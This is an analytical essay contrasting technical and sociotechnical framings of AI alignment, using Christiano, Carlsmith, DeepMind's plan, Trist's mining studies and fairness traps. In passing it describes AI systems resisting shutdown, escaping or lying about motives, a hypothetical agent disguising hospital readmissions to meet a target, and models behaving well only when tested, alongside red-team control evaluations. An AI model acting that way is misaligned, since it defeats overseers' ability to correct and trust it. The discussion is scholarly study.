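# Technical and sociotechnical framings of the AI alignment problem

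## The alignment problem and two ways of dividing it

AI alignment is the goal of having an artificial intelligence system act as some person or group intends, or as some standard requires. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, traces the worry behind this goal to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people should be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. The warning became more pressing as AI systems began to write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Many researchers now work on alignment, but they disagree about what the word covers.

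*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the common definition of alignment as making an AI system's goals, values and behaviour match what its creators or operators intend. In practice, researchers mostly use a narrower definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because nobody yet knows what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have.

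Neither definition specifies whose intentions count. The person or body on whose behalf an AI system acts is usually called its principal, a term borrowed from law and economics. One system can have several. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, uses "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. It distinguishes them from third parties, whose interests count but who give no instructions. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* names the principals as Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. Even a system with a single principal could be aligned to different targets, because a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values can all differ, as the philosopher Iason Gabriel has pointed out.

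In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a narrow sense of alignment, now usually called intent alignment. An AI system A is aligned with an operator H when A "is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition concerns A's motives, not its competence. If A buys apples for H because it believes H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges, A has made a mistake but is still aligned, because it was trying to get H what H wanted. More knowledge would make A a better assistant without making it any more aligned. Christiano chose this definition to isolate what he considered the most urgent part of the problem. He acknowledged that it is very imprecise, because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and "what H wants" is even harder to define.

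Other technical researchers define alignment differently. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a view on which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it, so aligning it means making it better at those tasks. This is close to the opposite of Christiano's usage. A system that behaves well only because it expects an inspection would count as aligned under this behavioural definition but not under Christiano's.

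### How developers train models toward a target

Two training methods come up throughout the debate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these ratings, then adjust the original model so that its answers get high scores from the second.

The other method starts from written principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution. According to Fortune (2026), the model criticises and revises its own answers against those principles during training, so the developer does not rely on human ratings alone. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic also uses the constitution to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses.

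Neither method guarantees the result. Ratings and principles are finite stand-ins for what people want, and the model has to generalise from them to situations that nobody rated or wrote about. Askell and colleagues themselves warn that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals. Both methods are also applied before the customer adds the deployment context, which consists of its own instructions, data, staff and permissions.

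In the technical framing, alignment is an engineering problem involving one AI system and one principal. Proponents may still consider the remaining questions important (who should be the principal, whether the principal's aims are good, and what law should bind both), but they think other people or other research should handle them separately.

### Where "sociotechnical" comes from

The word "sociotechnical" comes from studies of British coal mining. Under the older "hand-got" method, small groups of miners with their own leaders worked at the coal face and gained experience of the whole mining cycle. The mechanised longwall method replaced them with teams of 40 to 50 men spread over three shifts and a long face, each man with a specific task and none with a view of the whole operation. Trist and Bamforth (1951), in *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting*,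 examined how the change affected the men and their work. Lund, Johansson and Lööw (2024), in *The Designers' Perspective on Autonomous Mining Systems and Sociotechnology*, say that productivity fell. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, makes the milder claim that productivity in the industry failed to rise in step with mechanisation, and reports that absenteeism averaged 20%.

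Trist later described the case that gave the idea its positive content. In 1949 he was at the Tavistock Institute, a London research body, where Ken Bamforth, a former miner, was training in industrial fieldwork. Bamforth went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found men working a new seam, the Haighmoor, in a way he had not expected. Better roof control had made a short coalface possible, and the miners, with union support, had proposed how to staff it. Largely autonomous groups swapped roles and shifts with minimal supervision. Trist visited and found low absenteeism, few accidents and high output.

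This is thin evidence. It concerns one seam, recalled three decades later by a founder of the theory that grew out of it. The seam's physical conditions also differed from those of the longwall faces, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the way the men organised themselves. The case does support the more modest point that mechanised mining could be organised in more than one way, and that managers and miners had a choice.

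Trist concluded that the basic unit of study should be the whole work system, people and equipment together, rather than the single jobs an engineer could divide it into. This led to the principle of joint optimisation, which Abbas and Michael (2023), in *Socio-Technical Theory*, explain as giving equal consideration to the technical and human sides throughout a design. The best arrangement for the whole usually requires accepting less than the best for each part. The principle applies to social scientists as much as engineers, so a social critique of a machine requires knowing how the machine works. In a passage that Abbas and Michael quote, Trist and Bamforth insisted that one can understand the social and psychological side of mining "only in terms of the detailed engineering facts".

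Trist also worked at several scales: the work group with its equipment, the whole organisation, and what he called macrosocial systems, such as communities and industrial sectors. He named hospitals as inherently sociotechnical, though he did not think all institutions were sociotechnical.

Applied to AI, "sociotechnical" keeps the idea that the social and technical parts have to fit together. In *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) count data, model architecture and training algorithms as technical, and people and their interaction with machines as societal. They argue that alignment methods take the objective as given, and so leave a gap between the context in which developers build a model and the one in which people use it. They illustrate a remedy with two AI agents dividing a cake. Each agent wants as much as possible,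 while their host wants equal shares. The host could retrain the agents to care about fairness, but in the paper's solution the host instead adds a rule that whoever cuts the cake chooses last. The agents then divide the cake equally, although their goals haven't changed.

The sociotechnical framing is the view that alignment is a property of an AI system together with the people, organisations, rules and incentives around it. The meaning of "sociotechnical" has broadened somewhat since 1951. Trist's miners were inside the work system and ran its machinery, whereas many of the people an AI system affects never use it and may not know it exists.

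### One hospital, two diagnoses

In a hypothetical case, a hospital admits 12,000 patients a year. They stay six days on average, and 12% are readmitted within thirty days. The managers give an AI agent access to the bed system, the scan schedule and the discharge paperwork, and tell it to shorten stays without raising thirty-day readmissions. A year later, the average stay is four and a half days and the readmission rate is still 12%. The agent did not falsify anything or discharge anyone a doctor wanted to keep.

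Half a day of the saving came from ending delays over scans and forms, which burdens nobody. The other full day was care, such as washing, lifting and watching for a fever, which patients still need and now get at home. That moves 12,000 days of care a year out of the hospital. If one patient in three needs somebody in the house all day, relatives provide 4,000 of those days unpaid, some of them on leave from their jobs, and the town's visiting nurses and family doctors provide much of the rest. The hospital's accounts don't include any of this work.

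Under the technical framing, the agent is aligned with the hospital. It was trying to do what the managers wanted, which meets Christiano's definition, and it behaved as they intended, which meets the Singapore working definition. The fault is in the managers' goal. They should choose a better one, or a regulator or insurer should make them do so.

On Christiano's definition, the agent would not be misaligned just because the managers were appalled when they found out, since he counts ignorance of a side effect, or of the principal's dislike of it, as a gap in knowledge. The agent could be misaligned if it had predicted that they would object and had kept quiet because asking would slow the discharges, since an assistant that is trying to do what its principal wants also has to judge when to ask. If the agent had held readmissions at 12% by recording returning patients under some other heading,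 it would be misaligned on any of these definitions. The narrow definition is meant to pick out this kind of failure.

Großmann warns that unless people specify the intention before looking at the outcome, they can redescribe almost any harm as "unintended", and misalignment becomes a catch-all explanation for failure. Großmann therefore separates two uses of "misalignment": departure from a specified target, and behaviour that produces harmful results. The hospital's agent is misaligned only in the second sense, since it meets its target but does harm. People who argue about whether it is aligned without saying which sense they mean will not settle the question.

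Under the sociotechnical framing, the trouble started earlier, when the managers analysed only the hospital. Hospital staff, relatives and visiting nurses share the work of a patient's recovery, so the system includes them all. Shortening stays improved the hospital's part of that system at the expense of the others. The managers could not see this from the limit on readmissions, which covers only harm that sends patients back to the hospital. The remedies are to count days of care both in and out of the hospital, to give families and the town a say in the target, and perhaps to spend part of the saving on home nursing.

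A defender of the technical framing can answer that all this amounts to a better goal, which is what the technical diagnosis recommended. That is partly right, and the two sides could well end up giving the agent the same instruction. But the sociotechnical side also asks how the better goal would ever come about, since the managers' figures are excellent and the families, who know what is wrong, are not principals and cannot change the instruction. The sociotechnical side, in turn, has trouble deciding how far to widen the system it studies. If relatives cut their working hours, this also affects their employers and their pensions. Trist's scales offer places to stop but no rule for choosing among them, and each widening makes the system harder to study.

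Concern for people outside the relation between system and principal can enter through training as well as through institutions, so the line between the framings does not fall neatly between work on models and everything else. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to give weight to the interests of third parties, and they generally rank being broadly ethical above being helpful. They also ask it to respect an operator's right to make reasonable product decisions without justifying them. An agent trained in this way might well tell the managers about the burden on the families. Whether it should do more than that is open to argument.

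### Four claims inside a framing

Someone who calls alignment technical or sociotechnical may be making any of four claims, and each needs a different kind of support.

The claim may be about the word "alignment". Whether the word should cover the hospital case is a choice of vocabulary. The arguments for it concern clarity and convenience, and no fact about the families could settle it. The choice still matters because a field's name influences what people fund and study. In the discussion that followed his 2018 definition, Christiano conceded that it is bad to use a definition to raise or lower the priority of research.

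It may be about what causes harm, a factual question that can at least sometimes be tested. If zealous human discharge planners replaced the agent and pursued the same target, the same families would be harmed, whereas giving the agent a different target would remove much of the harm. In this case, the cause lies in the goal and the institution that set it. In the variant where the agent disguises readmissions, the test instead points to the agent, since an honest agent with the same target would not have disguised them.

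What to research first depends on what causes the harms, but also on how bad the possible harms are, how tractable the problem is and who is already working on it. Someone can believe that institutions cause most of today's AI harms and still put model-level research first because of what much more capable systems might do later.

Responsibility need not follow cause either. One can hold the hospital accountable for the families' burden and still expect the developer to build an agent that asks before it shifts burdens onto strangers. Großmann holds that delegating an action to an AI system should not erase human or institutional responsibility, and that whoever deploys an agent, enables its actions or supplies its resources should remain identifiable and accountable.

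Großmann's paper also shows that the four can combine freely. It sides with the narrow camp on what the word means, at least in tying misalignment to a target fixed beforehand. Its view of causes is firmly sociotechnical, since it holds that individually aligned systems can do harm through their interactions with one another and with institutions. Its priority is to spend now on more resilient institutions, without waiting for a solution to alignment that may never come. A researcher who works only on the motives of a single model could accept the first two of these positions and reject the third.

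## The case for a narrow technical problem

Few defenders of the technical framing claim that it covers everything that could go wrong with AI. In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano said that he worked mostly on intent alignment and granted that AI could go badly in other ways. He and others defend a division of labour in which some researchers work out how to build systems that try to do what their principals want, and may rightly leave the choice of aims and the governance of AI to other people and fields. Several separate arguments support this division, some stronger than others.

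### Systems that nobody can aim

Suppose the managers in the hospital case listen to the families and tell their agent to count days of care at home as well as in the ward. The new target helps only if the agent pursues it. An agent that met the old limit by recording returning patients under another heading could cheat on the new target in the same way, even if a parliament or a patients' council had set it. People who disagree about what AI should do therefore share an interest in someone learning how to make it pursue a given target.

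Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) also connect alignment to government regulation in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They write that if developers learn to align models to arbitrary training targets, governments will be able to regulate models to "fuzzy specifications", meaning standards too loose to spell out as exact rules.

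People could also aim such a system at bad goals. In the comments under Christiano's *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022), a reader asked why anyone should work on AI that serves its designer, which might concentrate power in a few hands, instead of AI that serves humanity's overall values. Christiano doubted that a technology could serve humanity as a whole without also being able to serve some part of it. The reader replied that a small group's values might not be well defined. Moral progress might need a large and diverse population, in which case a method for working out people's considered values could return no answer for a small group. Nobody has built either kind of system, so both positions are conjecture. If Christiano is right, any AI that can serve humanity can also serve a small group, and people will have to deal with that danger by some means other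 than the design of the AI.

### What would count as a solution

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who later helped write Claude's constitution, tries to define the narrow problem precisely in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025). He starts from two goals, Safety and Benefits. Safety means avoiding loss of control, in which AI systems "go rogue" on such a scale that they become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. A system goes rogue when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown, escaping from its operating environment or lying about its motives. Benefits means gaining access to the main good things that superintelligent AI could do, meaning AI that is vastly better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task. The problem arises because pursuing Benefits can lead to failure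 on Safety.

Carlsmith counts the problem as solved if people achieve both goals, have built superintelligent agents, and can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial abilities. He says people *avoid* the problem if they never build such agents, and *handle* it if they build them without losing control but cannot safely use most of what the agents can do. They might, for example, trust the agents only with mathematics.

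Given this taxonomy, aiming superintelligent agents is necessary only if somebody is going to build them, because people might get many of the benefits from narrower systems, from agents only somewhat better than humans, or from enhanced human minds. Carlsmith concentrates on solving the problem because he thinks somebody may build superintelligent agents quite soon, even if it would have been better not to.

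Carlsmith's definition is deliberately narrow. It requires access to the benefits of superintelligent AI, but not that anyone uses that access well. Under this definition, a totalitarian regime that has safe superintelligent AI and uses it mainly for bad ends has still solved the problem. An AI general that invades a neighbouring country because a dictator wants it to has not gone rogue, though it would if it refused to hand back control of the army. Carlsmith thinks discussions of alignment have too often conflated how to keep AI systems from seeking power in unintended ways with how to make sure things turn out well when AI systems do hold power.

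He also doesn't require a solution to work for ever more powerful systems, let careful developers keep pace with reckless ones, or produce AI that shares the values people would hold after ideal reflection. It need not even prevent a disaster in the next few years, since one developer could solve the problem while another's rogue system was already loose. He says that solving the problem is not enough on its own, and he hopes it will provide safe, superintelligent help with everything else, including governance and coordination between rivals. But this leaves the remaining work to whoever controls the AI, and nothing in his definition ensures that they will do it.

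### Failures that researchers can recognise

A good part of a narrow problem's appeal is that researchers can recognise and count its failures. For example, an auditor could compare a hospital's records with its patients to settle whether its AI agent falsified readmissions, but people could argue indefinitely about how much care the hospital should leave to families. In a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, Christiano argued that researchers can study failures in advance with clear measurements of success.

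Shah and colleagues describe two tests that use a red team (people whose job is to attack a system). In the first, which they call a control evaluation, the red team trains or prompts a model to attempt a harmless stand-in for real harm, then observes how far the model gets past the safeguards. In the second, an alignment stress test, the red team tries to show that an assumption in the developer's plan is false, sometimes by building a model that has the failure in question. If the red team succeeds, the developer learns something definite about the plan.

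A reader of Christiano's 2022 post asked how he would judge whether OpenAI's GPT-4 posed a significant risk of killing everyone. Christiano said he would first test whether the model could do it if it tried. If a model might be capable of taking over, and its training might plausibly lead it to try, he would put the burden of proof on the developers, who would have to name the experiments that made them confident it wouldn't. He thought GPT-4 passed the first test because it was not capable enough.

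These procedures are much clearer than the definition they serve, although a model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. The most feared failures are also the hardest to measure. Christiano said at about the same time that his research centre took a very theoretical approach because he worried that the problems it studied might be difficult to investigate until shortly before they became catastrophic. Alfour was pessimistic partly because of a race to the bottom between developers and a shortage of time. A race is a problem between institutions, but it partly determines whether technical researchers finish their work before it is needed.

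### A mistake that nobody can undo

Developers of most technologies release a product in stages, watch what goes wrong and fix it. Shah and colleagues call this approach "observe and mitigate" and recommend it for many AI risks. They reject it for harms severe enough to significantly damage humanity, because people can't wait for one to happen before deciding what to do. In a 2022 post, Christiano gives a similar argument as the most important reason to work on alignment. He thinks that without alignment work, AI systems are reasonably likely to cause an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction, and he puts the total risk at around 10–20%.

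He stated that figure without arguing for it, but he had sketched the reasoning when discussing his 2018 definition. AI built on present understanding might well not try to do what people want. Once AI is competent enough, its intentions would probably shape the future. Understanding may not improve enough before developers are able to build such AI, and they may build it anyway. If, for illustration, each of these four claims had a probability of 65% given the ones before it, the probability of all four would be about 18%. A risk in Christiano's range therefore does not require near-certainty about any single claim, but it is sensitive to each one. Lowering one probability to 10% and leaving the others at 65% would reduce the total to under 3%.

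Rohin Shah, who later led the DeepMind paper, gave another reason for drawing the line where Christiano did. One way to divide the work of building a good AI system is to define the behaviour people want and then optimise for it. Danger arises in both halves, because the definition may be wrong and the optimised system may break down in new situations. Christiano's definition instead divides the work into motivation and competence. Shah thought this puts the urgent difficulty in motivation, since a system that tries to do what people want will make mistakes but is much less likely to cause human extinction.

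Wei Dai, another participant, disagreed that the urgent problems fall so neatly on one side of Christiano's division. He argued that an AI system with excellent motives could still damage its users' values. It might give them power faster than their moral judgement could adapt, offer them options they find irresistible, or sincerely present them with a wrong but extremely persuasive philosophical argument. Dai also considered it crucial to protect people's values against manipulation by other AI systems, which Christiano's division counts as a matter of competence. Shah replied that a well-motivated system would probably see that it should help people understand their values and put off irreversible actions until they did. He was less optimistic about manipulation, because resisting it takes great skill and leaves no time to acquire that skill, but he thought it a more distant problem.

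Dai's examples matter because they too might be irreversible. The argument from stakes strongly supports working on loss of control, but gives less support to the view that loss of control is uniquely serious. Christiano partly accepted this. He withdrew his remark that the problems outside his definition were much less urgent, and said it was not obvious that alignment had higher priority than those problems. He kept the definition because he thought the problems were different in kind, and he wanted people to be able to compare their importance and work on them separately.

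### Who gets to choose

Knowing how to train a model gives an engineer no special right to decide what it should be for. In Christiano's 2022 post, solving the technical problem lets each developer decide whether its systems produce sexual content or comment on current politics. Customers will choose which AI to use, and legislators will decide what to restrict. Christiano has opinions about these choices but does not think it is his job as an alignment researcher to push for any of them. He worried that if companies presented very cautious, inoffensive chatbots as the great success of alignment, people who found the chatbots annoying would turn against alignment itself. His one exception to this neutrality is that developers should not deploy systems with a significant risk of killing everyone. Shah and colleagues similarly leave it to society, not Google DeepMind, to decide which harms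 count as severe.

In the comments, Christiano used this to criticize more ambitious projects. He disliked trying to empower humanity through the design of AI, because this tends to shift power to people who make detailed technical decisions that most others cannot follow. He preferred that AI agents act for people within institutions the public can understand. This is a fair challenge to training the public good directly into a model, since somebody still has to define it.

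The weak point is the word "we" in claims about what we want from AI. According to The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*, "we" currently means private companies. If the developer is the principal, solving the narrow problem lets the developer choose the values until a law or a competitor takes that choice away. Christiano expected competition to do much to limit developers' power. He thought there would be few very large training runs but that developers' profit margins would stay reasonable, because cartels are illegal and high prices attract new entrants. His reader replied that developers could collude in other ways, such as by training the same ideology into all their models. Christiano thought this would also be illegal if it put the company's preferences above its customers', and that it would make the company an obvious political target.

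Both were predicting how markets and courts will behave, and alignment researchers have no special authority on that subject. The argument from legitimacy is a good one where public institutions can actually make the choices that engineers leave to them. Otherwise, an engineer who stays neutral in effect leaves the choice to an employer.

Carlsmith raises a different difficulty. If AI systems are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter in their own right, then learning to control them is already morally loaded. He assumes in his work that it is good for humans at least to know how to prevent rogue behaviour, but he fears that his research could contribute to an unjust form of control. So at least one normative question, whether to develop the means of control at all, arises before anything is handed over to politics.

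### How Google DeepMind divides the work

Shah and colleagues show how the division looks inside a company. They sort the ways AI could cause severe harm into four areas, based on what drives the risk and therefore what would reduce it. *Misuse* is when a user intentionally gets the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. *Misalignment* is when the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, where "knowingly" is very broad and includes learned biases. *Mistakes* are harms the system causes without realising it. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. *Structural risks* come from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented the harm.

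Shah and colleagues limit their plan to misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes because no adversary is involved, so ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, should work about as well as it does for human errors. They also expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely. They leave out structural risks because the category is much bigger, each risk may need its own remedy, and the remedies often require new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot easily supply. They exclude most governance questions too, though they call technical work only half of the picture and governance "equally if not more important". Safeguards against misuse, for example, depend on governance because if only one developer adopts them, an attacker can switch to another developer's less secure model.

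This version of the technical framing extends beyond the model. In case training fails, Shah and colleagues also plan to treat the AI system as an untrusted insider, restricting its access, logging its actions and monitoring it, much as a bank does with its staff. Their approach is narrow in a different respect, because it concentrates on cases where a human or machine acts against the developer's intent.

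The harm caused by the hospital's agent fits none of the four areas neatly. It is not misuse, because the managers intended no harm, and it is not misalignment unless the agent knew that it was acting against the developer's intent. Mistakes in the paper's sense follow directly from a short sequence of outputs, whereas the burden on the families built up over a year. Structural risks are those that no single person could have prevented, but the managers could have set a different target. Shah and colleagues say that their areas are not exhaustive, and the hospital's harm falls far below their threshold of severity. Still, if a larger harm arose in the same way, a company that followed this scheme could reasonably conclude that someone else was responsible for addressing it.

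### One interface or many

In 2022 the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, at Charles University in Prague, announced a programme that rejected the idea of a self-contained technical problem. The programme's basic unit is the "alignment interface", the boundary between any two systems with different goals. There is one between developers and their AI system, and there are others between companies, governments and publics, each with its own alignment problem. The group objected that most research picks one interface and sets aside the rest, which makes sense only if the problems are independent or nearly so. Its typical example was the plan to align the first powerful AGI with its creators and assume that the AGI will then deal with politics.

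The group thought it quite likely that the problems interact strongly. Aligning a system that is very good at modelling and persuading people would change politics and perhaps relations between states. The group also pointed out that principals often want incompatible things, so "aligned with this person" can have several meanings. An apparently successful AI might find it useful to make its principal more consistent, which the group considered potentially dangerous.

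Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligent AI, replied that the interface between "AI developers" and "one AI" is far more difficult and lethal than any other, and different in kind. He said that if an employee sold a laboratory's code to China, which then destroyed the world with it, this would be a horrible security problem, but one that has nothing in common with the skills needed to build an AGI that doesn't destroy the world. He suspected that people were turning to problems like cooperation inside laboratories because these looked less unsolvable, then drawing neat diagrams to suggest a connection with the hard problem. He accepted that governance work might leave the world better placed to use a technical breakthrough, but held that it could not succeed without one.

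Jan Kulveit, the group's co-founder and principal investigator (Filan, 2024, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*), traced the disagreement to continuity. He accused Yudkowsky of imagining that a single system suddenly becomes dominant in a world whose politics looks much like today's. Kulveit expected AI to improve more or less continuously, so that no one system would outmatch everybody else and politics would become very strange before the decisive period. In that case, people would have to align a whole ecosystem of AI systems and institutions. Others in the thread were not persuaded that continuity was the issue. One noted that Kulveit's label combined separate assumptions, including that progress will be slow and that models too weak to be dangerous can still help with alignment research.

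The doubters had the stronger argument on this point. Shah and colleagues also assume approximate continuity, and they still single out misuse and misalignment. Otherwise, the two sides were partly arguing about different questions. Yudkowsky was arguing about difficulty and skills, and the group about whether success on one problem depends on success on others. His example supports both claims. Guarding code and aligning an AI system take different skills, so different people should do the two jobs, but in his story a failure to guard the code is enough to destroy the world. Neither side offered measurements, and how strongly the problems interact remains a matter of judgement.

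### What the hand-over requires

Specialists can divide a job even when its parts affect one another, as a surgeon and an anaesthetist do. But those two are in the same room, and either can stop the operation. In AI, someone has to be doing the non-technical work, and technical results have to reach them while they can still refuse or change what happens next.

Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* estimates that 5–10 full-time researchers work on approaches that look beyond the individual AI agent, including the alignment of AI-assisted institutions and of economic or cultural systems. The figure leaves out the many lawyers, regulators and policy researchers who work on AI, so it suggests only that very few people study the boundary between the technical and social problems, not that nobody works on the social ones.

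If the other work lags, technical progress can do harm. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes four problems that could make alignment efforts increase large-scale risks, and recommends that institutions acting in the public interest plan for them. Christiano acknowledges one mechanism, that research on reducing AI's risks also makes AI development more appealing. He understands why people who dislike AI's effects might therefore resist such research, but thinks they should focus mostly on blocking harmful applications, or AI development altogether. That is reasonable advice for people with the power to block them, but the families in the hospital case lack that power, and a more reliable agent would carry out the managers' target more thoroughly.

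The defence also needs a point at which engineering stops and the choice of aims begins. It is debatable whether the two can be separated that cleanly, and even Christiano's definition leaves some of the choice to the system. An aligned assistant has to judge when to ask its principal, and developers influence that judgement through training, before any manager or legislator is involved.

### Casper's reply

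Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, answered Christiano's 2022 post with what he called "a reply but not an objection". He shared the worry about a backlash, but resisted the idea that work on existential safety is separate from work on present-day applications such as self-driving cars, recommender systems, AI weapons and discriminatory software. He argued that harms short of extinction matter in themselves, that work on them produces tools and laws that people can adapt to higher stakes, and that it wins allies for a field with too many critics.

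His examples make the point about tools and laws fairly convincing. Making self-driving cars safe requires better ways to detect and handle abnormal situations. A good recommender system has to distinguish what people want from what they appear to want, which is close to the central difficulty in Christiano's definition. Rules against discriminatory AI or the misuse of image generators would establish legal definitions of harm and methods of recourse, and might grow into a regime that slows the release of dangerous systems. Casper's claim about allies is weaker. He called it "overwhelmingly clear" that neglect of near-term work is the bigger cause of backlash, but his evidence was a number of conversations. One commenter, also without data, argued the reverse, that safety researchers would do better with the engineers who build AI if they kept their distance from campaigners against bias.

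Christiano agreed with what he took to be Casper's most important claims, that some near-future applications of alignment are plausible top priorities for altruists and that people with present-day uses for AI are worth helping and learning from. But he wanted to be explicit about the purpose of his own research. He was then working on mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks inside a model for signs that it is producing an output for an unusual reason. He thought this would seem a very odd way to prevent car crashes, and that trying to satisfy a reviewer who judged it by that goal would push the research in a bad direction.

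Casper doubted that the tools differ so much. He argued that every misaligned model has a bug, in that some set of inputs will make it do bad things, so a method that finds hidden deception should also help find faults in self-driving cars. Another participant objected that a test of whether a model is truthful would not help with a car, which can't drive well enough, rather than knowing how to drive safely and choosing not to. Casper answered that the probing technique behind the test could serve other purposes. They roughly agreed that improvements to a general method carry over to other uses, while refinements made for one application may not.

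Christiano can therefore accept that the two kinds of work share methods, and his 2022 post already recommended trying out alignment techniques on existing systems. He only has to maintain that they have different standards of success, because a tool that makes cars safer has not yet been shown to catch a model deceiving its overseers. Casper's legal examples require a larger concession. Defenders of the division of labour rely on regulators and courts to handle the problems that engineering doesn't solve, and those bodies are likely to learn how to deal with AI from disputes about cars, weapons and discrimination. Someone who works only on intent alignment therefore has a practical interest in how those disputes turn out.

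## What sociotechnical critics say a model-level framing leaves out

Defenders of the narrow problem openly acknowledge that it leaves things out, so pointing out an omission adds little. An omission matters more if nobody notices it, which can happen when the people who should do the remaining work never learn that it exists, or when a developer reports a result that stops being true once the system is in use. Critics from several fields claim that model-level work regularly has these effects. Some of their arguments support this claim, but the rest show only that other people have work to do.

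### Five ways to lose the context

Computer scientists rely on abstraction, describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that this fails for fairness, which is a property of social systems such as courts and employers, not of the software they use. They describe five "traps" for researchers trying to build fair machine-learning models. They were not writing about alignment, but Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, extended the traps to AI safety research, and all five are easy to see in a current AI assistant. Suppose a housing association uses a language model to read tenants' repair requests, answer them, and flag emergencies for a dispatcher.

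The *framing trap* is a failure to model the whole system in which a social goal should hold. Selbst and colleagues illustrate it with the risk scores that courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. A vendor may guarantee that racial disparities will stay below some level if courts use the recommended thresholds. But judges follow the scores only some of the time, and if they depart from them more often for one group, the guarantee no longer holds for the actual release decisions.

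In the housing case, suppose the North estate has 50 real emergencies and the South estate has 20. The assistant flags 80% of the emergencies on each, 40 at North and 16 at South. The dispatcher acts on all of North's flags but only half of South's, believing that South's tenants exaggerate. A plumber then comes the same day for 40 of North's emergencies (80%) but only about 8 of South's (40%). The developer's figure of 80% is correct for the assistant but overstates the service that South's tenants receive.

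Whether a model-level framing hides anything depends on what the developer claimed. "The assistant catches 80% of emergencies" is true, and it leaves the housing association responsible for what the dispatcher does. "The assistant treats both estates equally" sounds like the same result, but the association could easily take it as a promise about repairs. Selbst and colleagues recommend drawing the boundary of the analysis around at least one technical and one social element, which here could be the assistant and the dispatcher. They accept that including everyone connected to the system would lose the benefits of abstraction.

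The *portability trap* is a failure to see that a tool made for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another. Selbst and colleagues cite the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa, partly because the engineers had not considered how villages would share a generator or pay for electricity. A general-purpose language model is very portable, since the same model can serve a housing association, a law firm and a school. The association can describe its setting to the assistant in ordinary language, which is an advantage over the models of 2019, but the developer still ran most of its tests in other settings. Advice to withhold rent until the landlord fixes the boiler might be sound under one country's law and get a tenant evicted under another's. The customer is most likely to be misled, because a label such as "fair"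 or "safe" encourages people to reuse a tool without asking where it was tested.

The *formalism trap* is a failure to account for the full meaning of a social concept that no mathematical definition can settle. The same two estates illustrate it. Suppose the assistant flags 50 requests at North, of which 40 are emergencies, and 20 at South, of which 16 are. On both estates, 80% of flags are right and the assistant catches 80% of emergencies. But 10 of North's 50 minor requests (20%) are wrongly moved up the queue, against 4 of South's 80 (5%). If *p* is the share of requests that are emergencies, *v* the share of flags that are right and *c* the share of emergencies caught, the share of minor requests flagged by mistake is *c* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*). If two estates have the same *v* and *c* but different *p*, this share must differ too, unless the assistant never raises a false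 alarm.

Selbst and colleagues describe a dispute over the fairness of COMPAS, a risk score for defendants. Journalists at ProPublica showed that its error rates differed between groups, and its maker, Northpointe, replied that the test was equally accurate for each. People cannot use mathematics to decide which measure should be equal across groups. They have to look at the consequences, and a false alarm that gets a dripping tap fixed early is much less serious than one that keeps someone in jail. Fairness also depends on procedure. Firing someone because of race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, although the outcome is the same. Tenants might likewise accept a low place in a repair queue if they were given a reason and could appeal.

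Selbst and colleagues acknowledge that many fairness researchers already knew their definitions were simplifications. The danger is that experts may declare a problem solved by redefining it as one that a computer can solve. The same could happen in alignment training. People who rate an assistant's replies see only the replies, so someone who rates a reply about finding a plumber never learns whether the plumber came. If the developer then calls the model "helpful", readers may not realise how little the raters saw.

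The *ripple effect trap* is a failure to understand how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the people already there. When two otherwise identical hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians used the machines in an existing struggle over who had authority. People also adapt to being measured. Tenants will learn that "no heating, baby in the flat" brings a plumber, and the flags will become less reliable. The dispatcher may stop reading the messages, and managers may start judging caretakers by how many flags their buildings produce. Tests before release cannot capture these effects, because they are responses to the release, though a pilot study, which Selbst and colleagues recommend, could find some of them. Of the five traps, this one gives the best evidence that even a careful developer can miss a problem by working at the model level. Andrus and colleagues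 say that AI safety researchers do consider ripple effects, but narrowly. In their example, most technical researchers model how self-driving cars affect roads and traffic, but do not ask whether such cars should dominate transport at all.

The *solutionism trap* is the failure to recognise that the best solution may not involve technology. The housing association might do better to hire another plumber or replace North's boilers. Someone who starts with the assistant and then adds context never asks whether an assistant is needed. This is a good criticism of the association and whoever sold it the assistant. It applies much less to alignment research, because nobody expected alignment researchers to decide what housing associations should buy.

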